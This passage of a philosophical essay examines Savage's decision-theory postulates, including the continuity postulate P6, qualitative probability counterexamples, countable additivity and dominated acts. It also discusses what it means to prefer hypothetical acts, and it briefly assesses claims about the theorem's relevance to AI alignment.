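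No finite number of states is enough. Suppose there were finitely many. By P5 the agent prefers some prize to another, so at least one state is not null. Let *t* be a least likely non-null state. A bet on *t* is better than no chance of winning, so P6′ requires a division of the states into events strictly less likely than *t*. But one of those events must contain a non-null state, which makes the event at least as likely as *t*, a contradiction.

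Infinitely many states may not be enough either. If one state has probability 1/2, any event containing it has at least that probability, so the agent cannot divide the states into events that each have probability below 1/4.

P6 also excludes some agents whose states are infinitely divisible. Pawitan and Lee report that P6 is usually read to mean that no consequence can be infinitely better or worse than the others. If dying of food poisoning were infinitely bad for the cook, adding it to an act on any non-null event, however small, would ruin the act. P6′ excludes a similar ordering of events. In an example from Savage, the states are the points of two intervals, and the agent compares events by their size in the main interval, using the other only to break ties. The tie-breaking interval is more likely than the impossible event but less likely than any event with positive size in the main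 interval. Every finite division of the states contains an event with positive size in the main interval, so P6′ fails.

Savage acknowledged that John Maynard Keynes and the mathematician Bernard Koopman would object to P6′ for such reasons. A marksman's bullet must hit the wall somewhere, and a particular point on the bullet could hit a particular line on the wall. Koopman would call this more likely than the bullet hitting nothing, although both events have probability zero. P6′ rules out this distinction. Savage replied that the point and the line are mathematical idealizations of a dot and a band, and that how to treat the idealized case is a matter of taste. This is reasonable, but it means an agent who sides with Koopman violates P6′ without making a mistake.

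### From nearly equal pieces to a number

The coin was only a convenience. For the proof, Savage needs divisions into arbitrarily many almost equally likely pieces, meaning that no *r* of the pieces are together more likely than any *r* + 1 of them. He gets these divisions by halving events repeatedly:

1. Split an event into two parts and a remainder, such that either part together with the remainder is at least as likely as the other part.
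2. Move some of the remainder into the two parts so that this stays true, and so that what is left is no more likely than what was moved.
3. Repeat this forever. The remainder shrinks by at least half each time, so it eventually becomes less likely than any given non-null event *F*.
4. Combine everything that ever enters one part. This event is half of the original, and the rest is the other half.

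Step 3 depends on small events. P6′ lets us divide the states into a finite number *m* of events, each no more likely than *F*. If the remainder were always at least as likely as *F*, the remainder one step earlier would be at least as likely as two of these events together, the one before that at least as likely as four, and so on. With enough steps, the number of events would reach *m*, and part of the original event would be at least as likely as the set of all states, which is impossible.

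Halving the halves gives quarters, then eighths, and so on. To measure an event, Savage counts how many of *n* nearly equal pieces it takes to match it, as described earlier, and divides by *n*. If two events do not overlap, the count for their union can be as much as two below the sum of their separate counts, or one above it. With a million pieces, this is an error of at most two millionths. As *n* grows, the error shrinks to zero, so the probabilities add up exactly in the limit.

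### Five horses that fit no probability

More than one probability fits the cook's ranking of the three acts, but with five or more states there may be none that fits. Savage wrote in 1954 that it was an open question, stressed by de Finetti, whether every qualitative probability on finitely many states matches a numerical one. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that some do not, using the five-state ordering discussed earlier. Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, lists the four comparisons that no probability can satisfy together. In terms of a race among horses *a* to *e*, they are:

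| The bettor prefers a bet on | to a bet on |
|---|---|
| *a*, *c* or *d* | *b* or *e* |
| *a* or *e* | *c* or *d* |
| *b* or *c* | *a* or *d* |
| *d* | *a* or *c* |

No probability *P* matches these preferences, because the probabilities on the left would have to add up to more than those on the right, and both sides add up to 2*P*(*a*) + *P*(*b*) + 2*P*(*c*) + 2*P*(*d*) + *P*(*e*). Yet the four comparisons belong to a complete ranking of all 32 bets that satisfies P1 to P5. Such an example needs at least five states, since *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that every qualitative probability on fewer than five matches a numerical one.

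A finite ordering needs an additional condition, which *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) gives in a form due to the logician Dana Scott. The condition applies to any two equally long lists of events in which each state occurs as often on one list as on the other. If each event on one list is no more likely than its counterpart on the other, then each is exactly as likely as its counterpart. The lists can have any length, so this is an infinite system of what *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) calls "cancellation" conditions. They guarantee that a probability exists, but *Necessary and sufficient conditions for existence of a unique measure strictly agreeing* points out that it need not be unique, as with the cook's ranking, which satisfies them all.

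The bettor is not obviously irrational. Snow imagines someone holding the four preferred bets at a dollar each, and someone else holding the four rejected ones. Both collect 2 dollars if *a*, *c* or *d* wins and 1 dollar if *b* or *e* wins, although the bettor thinks the preferred bets are better. Snow concedes that this is less dramatic than the usual argument, in which incoherent bettors are certain to lose money. The bettor could also reply that these were four separate decisions, and that P1 to P5 don't cover holding several bets at once.

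Two coin tosses defeat this reply. Suppose the tosses, which have four possible outcomes, select a row of the table. One ticket gives its holder the bet on the left of that row, and a second ticket gives the bet on the right, for the same prize. Suppose also that the bettor believes the coin is fair and independent of the race. However the tosses turn out, the bettor prefers the left-hand ticket, so by P2 the bettor must prefer it overall. But whichever horse wins, the two tickets are equally likely to pay, with a chance of one half if *a*, *c* or *d* wins and one quarter if *b* or *e* wins. The bettor is therefore indifferent between the tickets given each horse, and by P2 must be indifferent overall. To avoid this contradiction, the bettor has to give up at least one of the four preferences.

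P6 is more than a technical convenience because P1 to P5 alone permit rankings that no expected-utility maximizer could have. P6 eliminates these rankings by adding events to which P2 then applies. An agent whose world has only five states, and who never combines them with anything else, can satisfy every rationality postulate even though no probability represents its ranking of events.

### Unions of infinitely many events

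Step 4 of the halving argument combines infinitely many events into one. This step relies on Savage's assumption that events are closed under countable unions, meaning that if *E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃ and so on are events, then "at least one of these obtains" is also an event. Mathematicians call a collection of events a sigma-algebra if it has this property and also contains the complement of each of its members. The assumption holds automatically if every set of states counts as an event, as in most of Savage's book.

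An agent who satisfies Savage's assumption must rank bets on events that no fixed number of coin tosses is certain to decide. One example is the event that the first head in a series of fair tosses comes on an odd-numbered toss, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. Any event that depends on a fixed number *n* of fair tosses has a probability of the form *k*/2ⁿ, which cannot equal 2/3. The odd-numbered-toss event is the union of infinitely many events: heads on the first toss, heads after two tails, heads after four tails and so on.

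Savage admitted that his requirement that infinite unions of events also be events "may seem peculiar". It is odd because his probabilities need to add up only over finitely many events. He kept the requirement because some of his theorems seemed to need it. Requiring only finite additivity is also why one act can be better than another in every state and still have the same expected utility.

He was also uneasy about counting every set as an event. Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski proved that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. So someone who thinks a particle is equally likely to be in any two regions of the same shape and size can't extend this opinion to every set of points. Savage thought it "a little more graceful" not to compare the more bizarre sets, and his proof still works if events form a smaller sigma-algebra.

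Gaifman and Liu proved that P6′ yields a unique probability without any infinite unions, though Abdellaoui and Wakker credit Igor Kopylov with first settling the question, in 2007. Gaifman and Liu keep the remainders that Savage eliminates. They split the set of all states into two parts and a remainder, split each part in the same way, and continue. After ten rounds they have 1,024 parts and 1,023 remainders. They show how to move portions of the remainders into the parts until all the remainders together are less likely than any given non-null event. Adding what is left to one of the parts produces a nearly equal division, which is all that Savage's counting requires.

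Without infinite unions, the agent may be able to divide an event in a given ratio only approximately. Gaifman and Liu show that this is enough to derive utilities for acts with finitely many consequences. The agent also needs far fewer events. With infinite unions, there must be at least as many events, and as many states, as there are real numbers. Without them, both can be countable, meaning that they can be listed in an infinite sequence. Gaifman and Liu build such models from any finite problem that satisfies P1 to P5 and whose ordering of events matches some probability, by repeatedly splitting its states. In some of these models, no event has a probability of exactly 1/2. Savage had noticed with some surprise that P6′ seemed to imply exactly equal divisions, but these models show that it does so only when infinite unions are also assumed.

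This means each of the cook's acts can depend on a finite number of tosses. The cook must still rank infinitely many acts, because the number of tosses has no upper limit, but never has to consider a bet that an endless series of tosses might leave undecided.

### A weaker condition

Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6 with two other conditions. One, called Archimedeanity, rules out any infinite sequence of disjoint, equally likely, non-null events. Every agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies it, since infinitely many equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1.

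The other condition, called solvability, is the structural one. Suppose that an act is worse than *g* if it yields a poor prize on some event *B*, and better than *g* if it yields a good prize on *B* instead. Solvability requires that *B* can be split in two so that the act is exactly as good as *g* when it yields the good prize on one part and the poor prize on the other. With P1 to P5, these conditions imply that the agent maximizes expected utility over acts with finitely many consequences. The probability is again unique, and the utility is unique apart from its scale and zero point.

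This theorem covers some agents with finitely many states. Someone who bets on a fair die for a single prize satisfies solvability, because each act is worth the number of faces on which it wins, and one can add winning faces one at a time until two acts match. Such finite cases are rare because the states must be equally likely and there can be only two levels of prize. With a third prize between the other two, an act that yields the middle prize on "six" and the worst prize otherwise would have to match an act that yields the best prize on only part of "six", but "six" cannot be divided. Abdellaoui and Wakker add that equally likely states can represent any rational probability, such as 3/5 when three of five states contain a good egg.

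Their theorem and Gaifman and Liu's do not cover the same agents, as the following cases show.

| Decision problem | P6 | Solvability |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a fair die for one prize | Fails | Holds |
| The doubtful cook's omelet problem | Fails | Fails |
| The same problem, with events that depend on the egg and any finite number of fair tosses | Holds | Fails |
| States are the rational numbers from 0 up to 1; events are finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints; probability is length; utilities are rational | Holds | Holds |

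Solvability fails in the problem with the tosses. The doubtful cook's probabilities for a good and a rotten egg are 0.6 and 0.4, so solvability requires some part of "the egg is good" to be exactly as likely as "the egg is rotten". That part would need two thirds of the event's probability, and no finite number of fair tosses produces that fraction. Abdellaoui and Wakker derive solvability from P6, but only when the collection of events is closed under countable unions.

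Another option is to build randomization into the acts instead of the states. *Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision Making* allows any number of states but assumes that the agent can also choose a fifty-fifty randomization between two acts.

### Can anyone imagine enough coin tosses?

Savage defends P6′ with a thought experiment. Suppose you would rather stake a gain on *C* than on *B*, and you can toss any coin you like *n* times. Savage thinks that if *n* is large enough, you would still rather stake the gain on *C* than on "*B* or this particular sequence", whichever of the 2ⁿ sequences it is. You do not have to think the coin is fair. De Finetti and Koopman had assumed exactly equal divisions of the states. For a coin to supply these, the agent would have to be convinced that it is perfectly fair, which Savage calls a considerable idealization. Gaifman and Liu agree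 that P6′ is the more intuitive assumption.

The thought experiment is convincing for a single preference. Someone who would rather bet on a good egg than on a rotten one is unlikely to change their mind because the bet on the rotten egg also wins if a coin lands heads twenty times in a row. But P6′ covers all the agent's preferences, including those between almost equally likely events, so there can be no limit to the number of tosses. A person who tossed a coin every second for 80 years would make about 2.5 billion tosses, which is a finite number.

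This limit matters little in practice. Ten tosses fix an agent's probability to within about a thousandth, and few decisions need more precision. Finitely many tosses are also enough to rule out orderings like the horse bettor's. Snow reports that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved this themselves, and that they framed the argument to avoid comparing a toss with one of the original events, or "heads and *A*" with "heads and *B*". The argument does compare "heads and *A*" with "tails and *A*".

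A more serious problem is that Savage's thought experiment supports much less than he concludes from it. The experiment concerns bets for a gain that the agent could receive in any state, whereas P6 applies to every act and every consequence. Savage says only that P6 seems acceptable for the same reason as P6′. But one application of P6 requires the cook to consider an act that is the same as throwing the egg away, except that ten heads in a row produce a six-egg omelet even if the egg is rotten. Being able to imagine the ten heads does not help the cook evaluate that omelet.

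Adding tosses increases the proportion of acts that give some state a consequence that could not occur there. In the original problem, 9 of the 36 acts, or one in four, give each state a consequence that could occur there. With ten tosses, only 3²⁰⁴⁸ of the 6²⁰⁴⁸ acts do, or one in 2²⁰⁴⁸. Gaifman and Liu's theorem with two constant acts avoids this problem because it needs only bets on two prizes and acts that assign consequences only to states where they can occur.

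The cook also can't consider so many acts one by one, and so would have to rank them by a rule. Gaifman and Liu think that people already do this with the original three acts. Their cook considers how likely the egg is to be good and how annoying it is to wash a saucer, rather than looking up a ready-made preference. If so, a cook could rank 6²⁰⁴⁸ acts only by already having something like probabilities and utilities, and it would be misleading to say that these come from the ranking. The theorem is still useful to such a cook, because it shows that any rule other than maximizing expected utility will violate one of the postulates somewhere.

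Snow also doubts whether imaginary coins belong in a theory of purely personal belief. According to Snow, de Finetti knew in 1949 that extra events could rescue his conjecture if it proved false, but he did not pursue the idea. Snow suspects that de Finetti liked the conjecture partly because it needed no gambling apparatus. This is a good objection to treating coins as part of what belief *is*. It has less force against using them to study which preferences are rational, since coins exist and a bookmaker could easily print the two tickets for the horse race. We can reasonably expect the agent to rank bets that combine tosses with real outcomes, as long as it could receive the prizes however those outcomes turn out, but the thought experiment gives no reason to expect it to rank the other bets.

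### Why no experiment can refute continuity

Pawitan and Lee suggest that Allais's problem shows people violating P6. In their version there are 100 tickets. One bet pays nothing on ticket 1 and 500,000 dollars on all the others. Another pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500,000 dollars on tickets 2 to 11, and 500,000 dollars on the rest, so it is clearly better. But if ticket 1 also pays 500,000 dollars in the first bet, that bet becomes a sure gain, and many people switch to it. Changing the outcome of an event with a one percent probability reverses their preference.

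But P6 requires only that *some* division of the states is fine enough, and a division into single tickets may be too coarse. Suppose ticket 1 pays the 500,000 dollars only if twenty coin tosses all land heads. The first bet is no longer a sure gain, and probably few people would switch to it.

A defender of P6 can answer any experiment by saying that a finer division of the states would have preserved the preference. Refuting the postulate would require a strict preference that fails to survive under every finite division, and an experimenter can try only finitely many. Some possible agents do violate P6. An agent might put a fixed premium on certainty, preferring a sure 500,000 dollars to some gamble but switching to the gamble as soon as the sure gain carries any risk. But if the experimenter stops at a risk of one in 2²⁰⁰, this agent will have made the same choices as one that ignores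 all risks below one in 2³⁰⁰, and the second agent may satisfy P6. In general, any finite record of strict preferences is compatible with P6 taken by itself, because we can suppose that the agent treats two acts alike whenever they differ only on events far smaller than any in the record.

Abdellaoui and Wakker's conditions are no easier to refute when there are infinitely many events. A violation of Archimedeanity is an infinite sequence of equally likely events, which nobody can finish observing. If an experimenter fails to find the part of *B* that solvability requires, that part may be among those not yet tried. We can show that an agent violates P6 if we know that it distinguishes only finitely many states, but we then learn of the violation by examining the states rather than the agent's choices.

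Continuity can still have observable consequences when combined with the other postulates. The horse bettor's four choices are consistent with P1 to P5, and by themselves they are consistent with P6, but no agent that satisfies all seven postulates could make them. We cannot tell from these choices which postulate the bettor violates. Perhaps the bettor has never considered events smaller than a single horse's victory, or perhaps the bettor considers coin tosses but violates P2 when combining them with the race. To find out, we would have to offer the bettor the two tickets.

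## Strictly better acts with the same expected utility

P6 requires infinitely many states, and the full act domain then includes acts with infinitely many consequences. One act dominates another if it is better in every state of some non-null event and no worse in any other state. When acts with infinitely many consequences are included, Savage's postulates don't guarantee that an agent prefers an act to one it dominates. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (Li 2026) presents a theorem from joint work with Jingni Yang about agents who satisfy all seven postulates. If every set of states is an event and the consequences fill an interval, such as the sums of money from nothing to one dollar, such an agent is indifferent between some act and another that dominates it. When there are too many states to list in a sequence, the proof needs an extra axiom of set theory.

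### Picking a whole number

Suppose that someone will pick a positive whole number and that the agent thinks every number equally likely. Each number is then null, as in the uniform probability that Savage mentions. One act pays 1/*n* dollars if the number is *n*, so it pays a dollar for 1, fifty cents for 2 and a cent for 100. The other act pays nothing. Let utility equal the payoff in dollars.

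The first act pays something whichever number comes up, so it dominates the second. The numbers from 1 to 99 add nothing to its expected utility, because each has probability zero and finitely many zeros add up to zero. Every other number pays at most a cent, so the expected utility is at most 0.01. Excluding the numbers up to 999 in the same way lowers the bound to 0.001, and so on. The expected utility is below every positive number and cannot be negative, so it is zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between this act and getting nothing.

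In *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, Stinchcombe (1997) explains where a uniform probability of this kind comes from. A set's probability is the value that its share of the first *n* numbers approaches as *n* grows. The even numbers get a probability of 1/2, the multiples of seven get 1/7, and the powers of two get 0. For some sets, the share never settles on a value. Numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up a ninth of the numbers below 1,000 but more than half of those below 2,000. A theorem guarantees that one can choose probabilities for all such sets so that the probabilities still add up, but it does not specify which ones to choose. The agent satisfies P6 because it can divide the numbers by their last three digits into 1,000 equally likely events, or by their last six into a million.

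An infinitely divisible state space can have states that can all be listed in a sequence. *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (Wakker, 1993) gives an example in which the states are the fractions between 0 and 1, the probability of an interval is its length, and the agent satisfies all of Savage's postulates. Only the events have to be as numerous as the real numbers.

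### The argument in general

Let *U* be the agent's utility, and suppose that it increases along the interval of consequences.

1. By Savage's theorem, the agent can divide any event in any ratio. A single state has no smaller parts, so it cannot have positive probability, and every state is null.
2. Take a non-null event *E* that consists of infinitely many null events *E*₁, *E*₂, *E*₃ and so on, none of which overlap. If one can list the states in a sequence, *E* can be the set of all states and each *E*ₙ a single state.
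3. Choose a consequence *x* at which utility does not jump upwards. One exists because an increasing function has at most a countable number of jumps, and an interval has more points than that. Then choose better consequences *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, such that *U*(*x*ₙ) is at most 1/*n* above *U*(*x*).
4. Let *g* yield *x* in every state. Let *f* yield *x*ₙ on each *E*ₙ, and *x* outside *E*. Then *f* dominates *g*.
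5. For any *N*, the events *E*₁ to *E*_N are null even when combined, and in the rest of *E* the gain from *f* is less than 1/*N*. The expected utility of *f* is therefore less than 1/*N* above that of *g*. Since this holds for every *N*, the two are equal.

The hard part is finding the event in step 2 when one cannot list the states, but symmetry can sometimes be used to find it. Suppose a spinner can stop at any point of its dial, and the agent thinks it is as likely to stop in a given set of points as in any rotation of that set. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali showed how to cut a circle into an infinite sequence of pieces that are all rotations of one another. The pieces are equally likely, so each must be null, and the agent values an act that pays 1/*n* dollars on the *n*th piece no more than an act that pays nothing.

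For probabilities without this symmetry, Li and Yang assume the axiom of constructibility, which roughly means that every set can be built in stages from explicit definitions. The usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. If no event like *E* existed, the union of any infinite sequence of null events would be null. Set theorists have shown that a probability on all sets of states can have this property only if a very special kind of infinite number exists. Constructibility rules out such numbers, so an event like *E* must exist.

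The argument needs only infinitely many levels of utility, not an interval of consequences, because Savage's utilities are bounded and must therefore cluster around some value. Suppose that *x* dollars have utility *x*/(*x* + 1), which is always below 1. In the whole-number example, an act that pays *n* dollars in state *n* has an expected utility of exactly 1, because its utility is as close to 1 as one likes in all but finitely many states. An act that pays a million dollars more in every state also has an expected utility of 1.

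### Earlier versions

Li names Wakker and Stinchcombe as the closest predecessors, but Stinchcombe traces the idea further back, to a 1962 paper by Adams. Seidenfeld and Schervish used the pair of acts, one that pays 1/*n* and one that pays nothing, in a 1983 footnote.

Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, proved a general result about a related requirement, stochastic dominance, which compares the chances of doing well instead of comparing consequences state by state. In the whole-number example, the first act has probability 1 of paying more than nothing and the second has probability 0, while both have probability 0 of paying more than any given positive sum. The strict version of stochastic dominance therefore requires an agent to prefer the first act. Savage's agents violate this strict version whenever their utilities include an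 interval and the probability is, loosely speaking, "constructive". Wakker also gave an example in which one act is better in every state and the agent is still indifferent.

According to Li, these were specific constructions, whereas the new theorem covers every probability that Savage's postulates allow. This is fair when the states are uncountable. When the states are the whole numbers, however, Stinchcombe had already remarked that any finitely additive probability would work if the states can be divided into arbitrarily unlikely events. The new proof adds little in that case, except that it allows discontinuous utility. Its main advance is to show that, given constructibility, a larger state space does not avoid the problem.

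### How much the agent can lose

Wakker notes that Savage's postulates always prevent the agent from strictly preferring the dominated act, and that they guarantee a strict preference for the better act when both acts have finitely many consequences. Two such acts can differ in only finitely many ways, so they divide the event on which one is better into finitely many pieces, at least one of which is non-null. If that piece has a probability of 0.01 and the gain there is 0.2, the better act's expected utility is at least 0.002 higher. The problem never affects the cook, however many coins someone tosses, and it does not arise in Gaifman and Liu's theorem, which covers only acts with finitely many consequences.

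Stinchcombe thinks that even the tied acts involve "not very much dominance". The agent will sell the act that pays 1/*n* dollars for one cent, because it would regret the sale only if *n* were below 100, an event to which it assigns probability zero. The million-dollar example looks worse but has the same explanation. The agent is certain that *n* will exceed any given limit, and at sums that large another million adds almost nothing to its utility. Someone who accepts the belief and the bounded utility has little reason to object to the indifference.

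Wakker nonetheless concludes that a bookmaker can exploit the agent, because the agent is willing to swap an act for one that is worse in every state. But the agent is only indifferent between the two acts, and Li acknowledges in the post that turning this indifference into a loss requires further assumptions about compensation and trade.

Adams's 1962 example, which Stinchcombe retells, is more troubling because the agent strictly prefers to accept each ticket it is offered. The agent's probability is an even mixture of the uniform one and one that gives each number *n* a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Number *n* therefore has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and these probabilities add to only 1/2. (Positive probabilities for single states violate P6, but including a spinner in the states would fix this.) Ticket *n* pays the agent 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars whatever happens and costs it 90 cents if the number is *n*. Each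 ticket's expected value is a tenth of the sum it pays, so the agent wants them all. Together the tickets pay 50 cents, but they cost 90 cents whichever number comes up, so the agent loses 40 cents in every state.

The sure loss requires infinitely many tickets. After the first ten, the agent has received 49.95 cents and has a 49.95 percent chance of losing 90 cents, which is still a good deal. A defender of finite additivity can reply that nobody will ever hold all the tickets, which is reasonable for a person placing actual bets. The reply is weaker coming from Savage, because he already asks his agent to rank acts with infinitely many consequences.

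### Countable additivity as a repair

In all these examples, infinitely many events have a union more likely than the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity rules this out and so implies strict dominance. Suppose that *f* dominates *g*, and let *D*ₖ be the event that *f* is better by more than 1/*k* in utility. Every state in which *f* is better belongs to some *D*ₖ. If all these events were null, their union would be null too, and *f* would not dominate *g*. So some *D*ₖ has positive probability *p*, and the expected utility of *f* is higher by at least *p*/*k*.

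Villegas (1964), in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras*, gave a condition on the ordering of events that makes the probability countably additive. If each event in a sequence contains the one before, and none is more likely than some event *B*, then their union must not be more likely than *B* either. An agent with uniform beliefs about the whole numbers violates this condition. For every *n*, it considers "the number is at most *n*" no more likely than an impossible event, but the union of these events is certain. Kenneth Arrow used this condition in 1965 to give a version of Savage's theorem with countable additivity. Abdellaoui and Wakker add to their own theorem a similar condition on preferences, which holds exactly when the probability is countably additive.

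The dominated acts and Adams's tickets provide the argument for countable additivity that Savage lacked, at least for anyone who thinks a rational agent should have sensible preferences about infinite collections of consequences or bets.

Countable additivity conflicts with the full act domain. If the states can be listed, each of them is null, so countable additivity would make the set of all states null too. Wakker explains that the same conflict arises for larger state spaces under the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Wakker adds that without this hypothesis, suitable probabilities may exist, but they cannot be constructed.

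The agent must therefore leave some sets of states without a probability, and a function counts as an act only if it does not depend on those sets. For the spinner, this is a small loss. Vitali's pieces are no longer events, so the function that pays 1/*n* dollars on the *n*th piece is no longer an act. No bookmaker could have offered that bet anyway, since Vitali's construction does not determine which piece contains a given point. Stinchcombe also observes that changing an act's consequence in any one state still yields an act.

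The whole numbers are a harder case. If each number is an event, so is every set of numbers, because it is a union of single numbers. The act that pays 1/*n* dollars is simple to describe and remains in the domain. The agent must instead give up the belief that all the numbers are equally likely. De Finetti considered such beliefs legitimate, and he saw the sets without a probability as a major objection to countable additivity.

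Stinchcombe's solution is to add states that lie, in effect, beyond all the whole numbers and have the probability that seemed to be missing. In these states, the act that pays 1/*n* pays nothing, because 1/*n* shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The two acts then pay the same with probability 1, and one beats the other only on a null event. De Finetti had dismissed an earlier proposal of this kind because it relied on fictitious entities. Stinchcombe replies that the new states are no less real for being unobserved at first, but concedes that the infinite constructions in the money pumps could be called fictitious too. The solution also changes the agent's beliefs, since an agent who was certain that the number would be one of 1, 2, 3 and so on now gives this probability zero.

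*Savage Without Monotonicity* lists five ways to block the result: countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, or a restriction on the acts, the consequences or the states. Adding the dominance axiom means giving up something else. An agent could satisfy it by ranking acts by expected utility and breaking ties in favour of the dominating act, but this agent would violate P6. It would strictly prefer the act that pays 1/*n* dollars to the act that pays nothing. That preference would reverse if the second act were changed to pay a dollar on any event with positive probability, and every finite division of the states contains such an event.

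### The suggestion about AI alignment

Li describes the mathematical claim as precise and its implications for AI alignment as speculative. Li suggests that someone who infers an agent's values by fitting an expected-utility model to its behaviour may be unable to distinguish an act from an improvement on it. Li also suggests that an agent might, under some conditions, accept dominated trades while carrying out a plan. The theorem establishes neither suggestion, and Li does not claim that any physical AI system needs the full domain.

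In a comment on another post, Li makes the stronger claim that agents who maximize expected utility by way of Savage's axioms are "blind to strict dominance". This goes too far, because such agents always prefer the strictly better act when the acts have finitely many consequences. A computer that stores each utility in 64 bits can distinguish at most 2⁶⁴ levels of utility, so it avoids this problem. Rounding may still hide small improvements from it, but that is a separate defect and needs a different remedy.

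The theorem does count against a coherence argument that relies on Savage's postulates, with the full domain, to show that an agent will always prefer a dominating act. Such an argument needs a further assumption. Li keeps the full domain because an artificial general intelligence should, by definition, be able to evaluate all acts. But an agent can be general enough to evaluate every bet anyone could offer it and still have no preference about Vitali's pieces.

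## What it could mean to prefer an act that cannot be performed

"Reversed bowl" is the act that yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and ruins everything if it is good. An agent with no preference about this act violates P1. Whether the cook lacks such a preference depends on what a preference is, and decision theorists disagree about that. Meacham and Weisberg list several conceptions in *Rejecting Representationalism*. They attribute to Savage the view that a preference is a disposition to choose, and to Joyce the view that it is a basic attitude. A preference could also be the result of a calculation from probabilities and utilities the agent already has, or a ranking that is merely consistent with the agent's real preferences.

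### A disposition to choose

On the first view, the cook prefers the bowl to "reversed bowl" if the cook would choose the bowl when offered only those two. Nobody has to make the offer, just as an honest official can be disposed to refuse bribes without ever being offered one. But the choice has to reflect the cook's current beliefs, and an offer can change those.

Suppose the confident cook, who gives a good egg a probability of 0.9, hears a friend sincerely offer "reversed bowl". The friend may have noticed something wrong with the egg, so the cook lowers that probability to 0.3. "Reversed bowl" now has an expected utility of 0.7 and the bowl 0.3, whereas before the offer they had 0.1 and 0.9. The cook would therefore choose "reversed bowl", and anyone who inferred the cook's earlier beliefs from this choice would wrongly conclude that the cook had thought the egg was probably bad.

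Offering someone a bet can change the beliefs that the bet is meant to measure. With ordinary bets one can prevent this, for instance by letting a die decide which bets to offer. The die doesn't help when the act cannot be performed, because the surprise is that anyone could keep such an offer. To believe a friend who promises a good omelette even if the egg is rotten, a cook must already have given up the belief that a rotten egg spoils an omelette.

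The problem is worse for self-contradictory acts, such as one that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. On David Lewis's standard theory of conditionals, every conditional with an impossible antecedent is true. So "if this were on offer, I would choose it" and "if this were on offer, I would reject it" are both true, and the agent strictly prefers each option to the other. Some philosophers reject this part of Lewis's theory, but they would still have to explain which choice the agent is disposed to make, and why.

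It is also hard to see what would give an agent such dispositions. Decision theorists often argue that an agent who violates the axioms will lose money to a shrewd bookmaker or be outcompeted by better choosers as they evolve. *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler 2004) questions both arguments. It suggests that people who kept paying to trade in a circle would notice long before they were ruined, and that we may have evolved to judge rotten meat but probably not global warming. Neither argument applies to "reversed bowl", since a bookmaker can't sell that act and our ancestors never faced it.

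One can type a description of both acts into a program and see which it returns, but what the answer shows depends on how the program treats the description. If the program takes it as information about which acts are available, its probabilities may change as the cook's did. If it treats the acts as hypothetical, its answer shows how it evaluates them rather than what it would do. The same is true of a person filling in a questionnaire or a language model stating a preference.

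### Savage's defence of hypothetical choice

Savage considers three ways to find out what people prefer: watching what they choose, asking how they feel, and asking what they would do. He regards the last as a compromise between rigour and economy for a theory that predicts behaviour. But he mainly wants people to use his postulates to check their own decisions for consistency, and he thinks asking oneself what one would do is exactly right for that. The cook can ask this without receiving an offer that would change the cook's beliefs.

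When Savage first considered Allais's two pairs of lotteries, he made the common choices, which together violate P2. He then rewrote the options as a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that the two pairs differed only in a consequence that both options in each pair shared. He reversed his preference in the second pair and felt that he had corrected an error. Nobody had offered him these lotteries, but comparing them exposed a conflict in his preferences and helped him resolve it.

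Savage also considered letting an agent leave some pairs of acts unranked, but he guessed that the theory would then lose much of its power and gain little realism. According to Molnar, Savage thought a rational agent would have the "capacity" to compare any two hypothetical decisions, so he does not need to assume that the agent has already made every comparison.

Savage's best argument for including "reversed bowl" comes from his definition of a consequence. A consequence includes everything the agent cares about, so its value cannot depend on how it came about. The cook therefore needs to consider only how good the omelet is and how likely the egg is to be rotten, not how a rotten egg could complete an omelet. On this view, Savage could tell Aumann that he was able to contemplate a dead woman restored to her husband because he did not have to imagine how it happened.

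This is a good defence of the ranking, but it makes the ranking depend on earlier judgements of value and likelihood, which Savage's theorem was supposed to derive from the ranking.

### A comparative judgement

Perhaps the cook can judge "reversed bowl" directly, without first assigning a value and a likelihood. Gaifman and Liu accept hypothetical acts as such, and call everyday hypothetical cases the "bread-and-butter" of decision theory. But they object to weighing a miracle on a par with real prospects, which they think takes more than being able to imagine the miracle.

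The cook can imagine several ways for a rotten egg to complete the omelet. A guest might secretly replace the egg, rotten eggs might turn out to be delicious, or the cook might witness a miracle. In the first case the omelet contains a different egg, in the second the cook may be too disgusted to eat it, and in the third the cook may stop caring about supper. Each story suggests a different place in the ranking. The cook can imagine all of them without choosing, but to rank the act, the cook must choose one or ignore them all. Savage would have the cook ignore them, because he takes the consequence to include everything that matters already. But if an ordinary evening matters to the cook, the consequence must include one, and an evening in which a rotten egg completes the omelet is not ordinary.

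Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, questions an even simpler judgement, that a constant act is exactly as good as its consequence. People know that their list of states may be incomplete, so an act that yields a six-egg omelet "in every state I have thought of" does not quite guarantee one. Modica's agent can therefore prefer a good consequence to its constant act, since something unforeseen might make things worse. When the consequence is bad, the agent can prefer the constant act, since something unforeseen might make things better.

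Suppose that one consequence *x*₀ is exactly as good as its constant act. Let *v*(*x*) be the value of having *x* itself, and *u*(*x*) the value of its constant act. Modica shows that

*u*(*x*) − *u*(*x*₀) = *α*(*x*) × (*v*(*x*) − *v*(*x*₀)),

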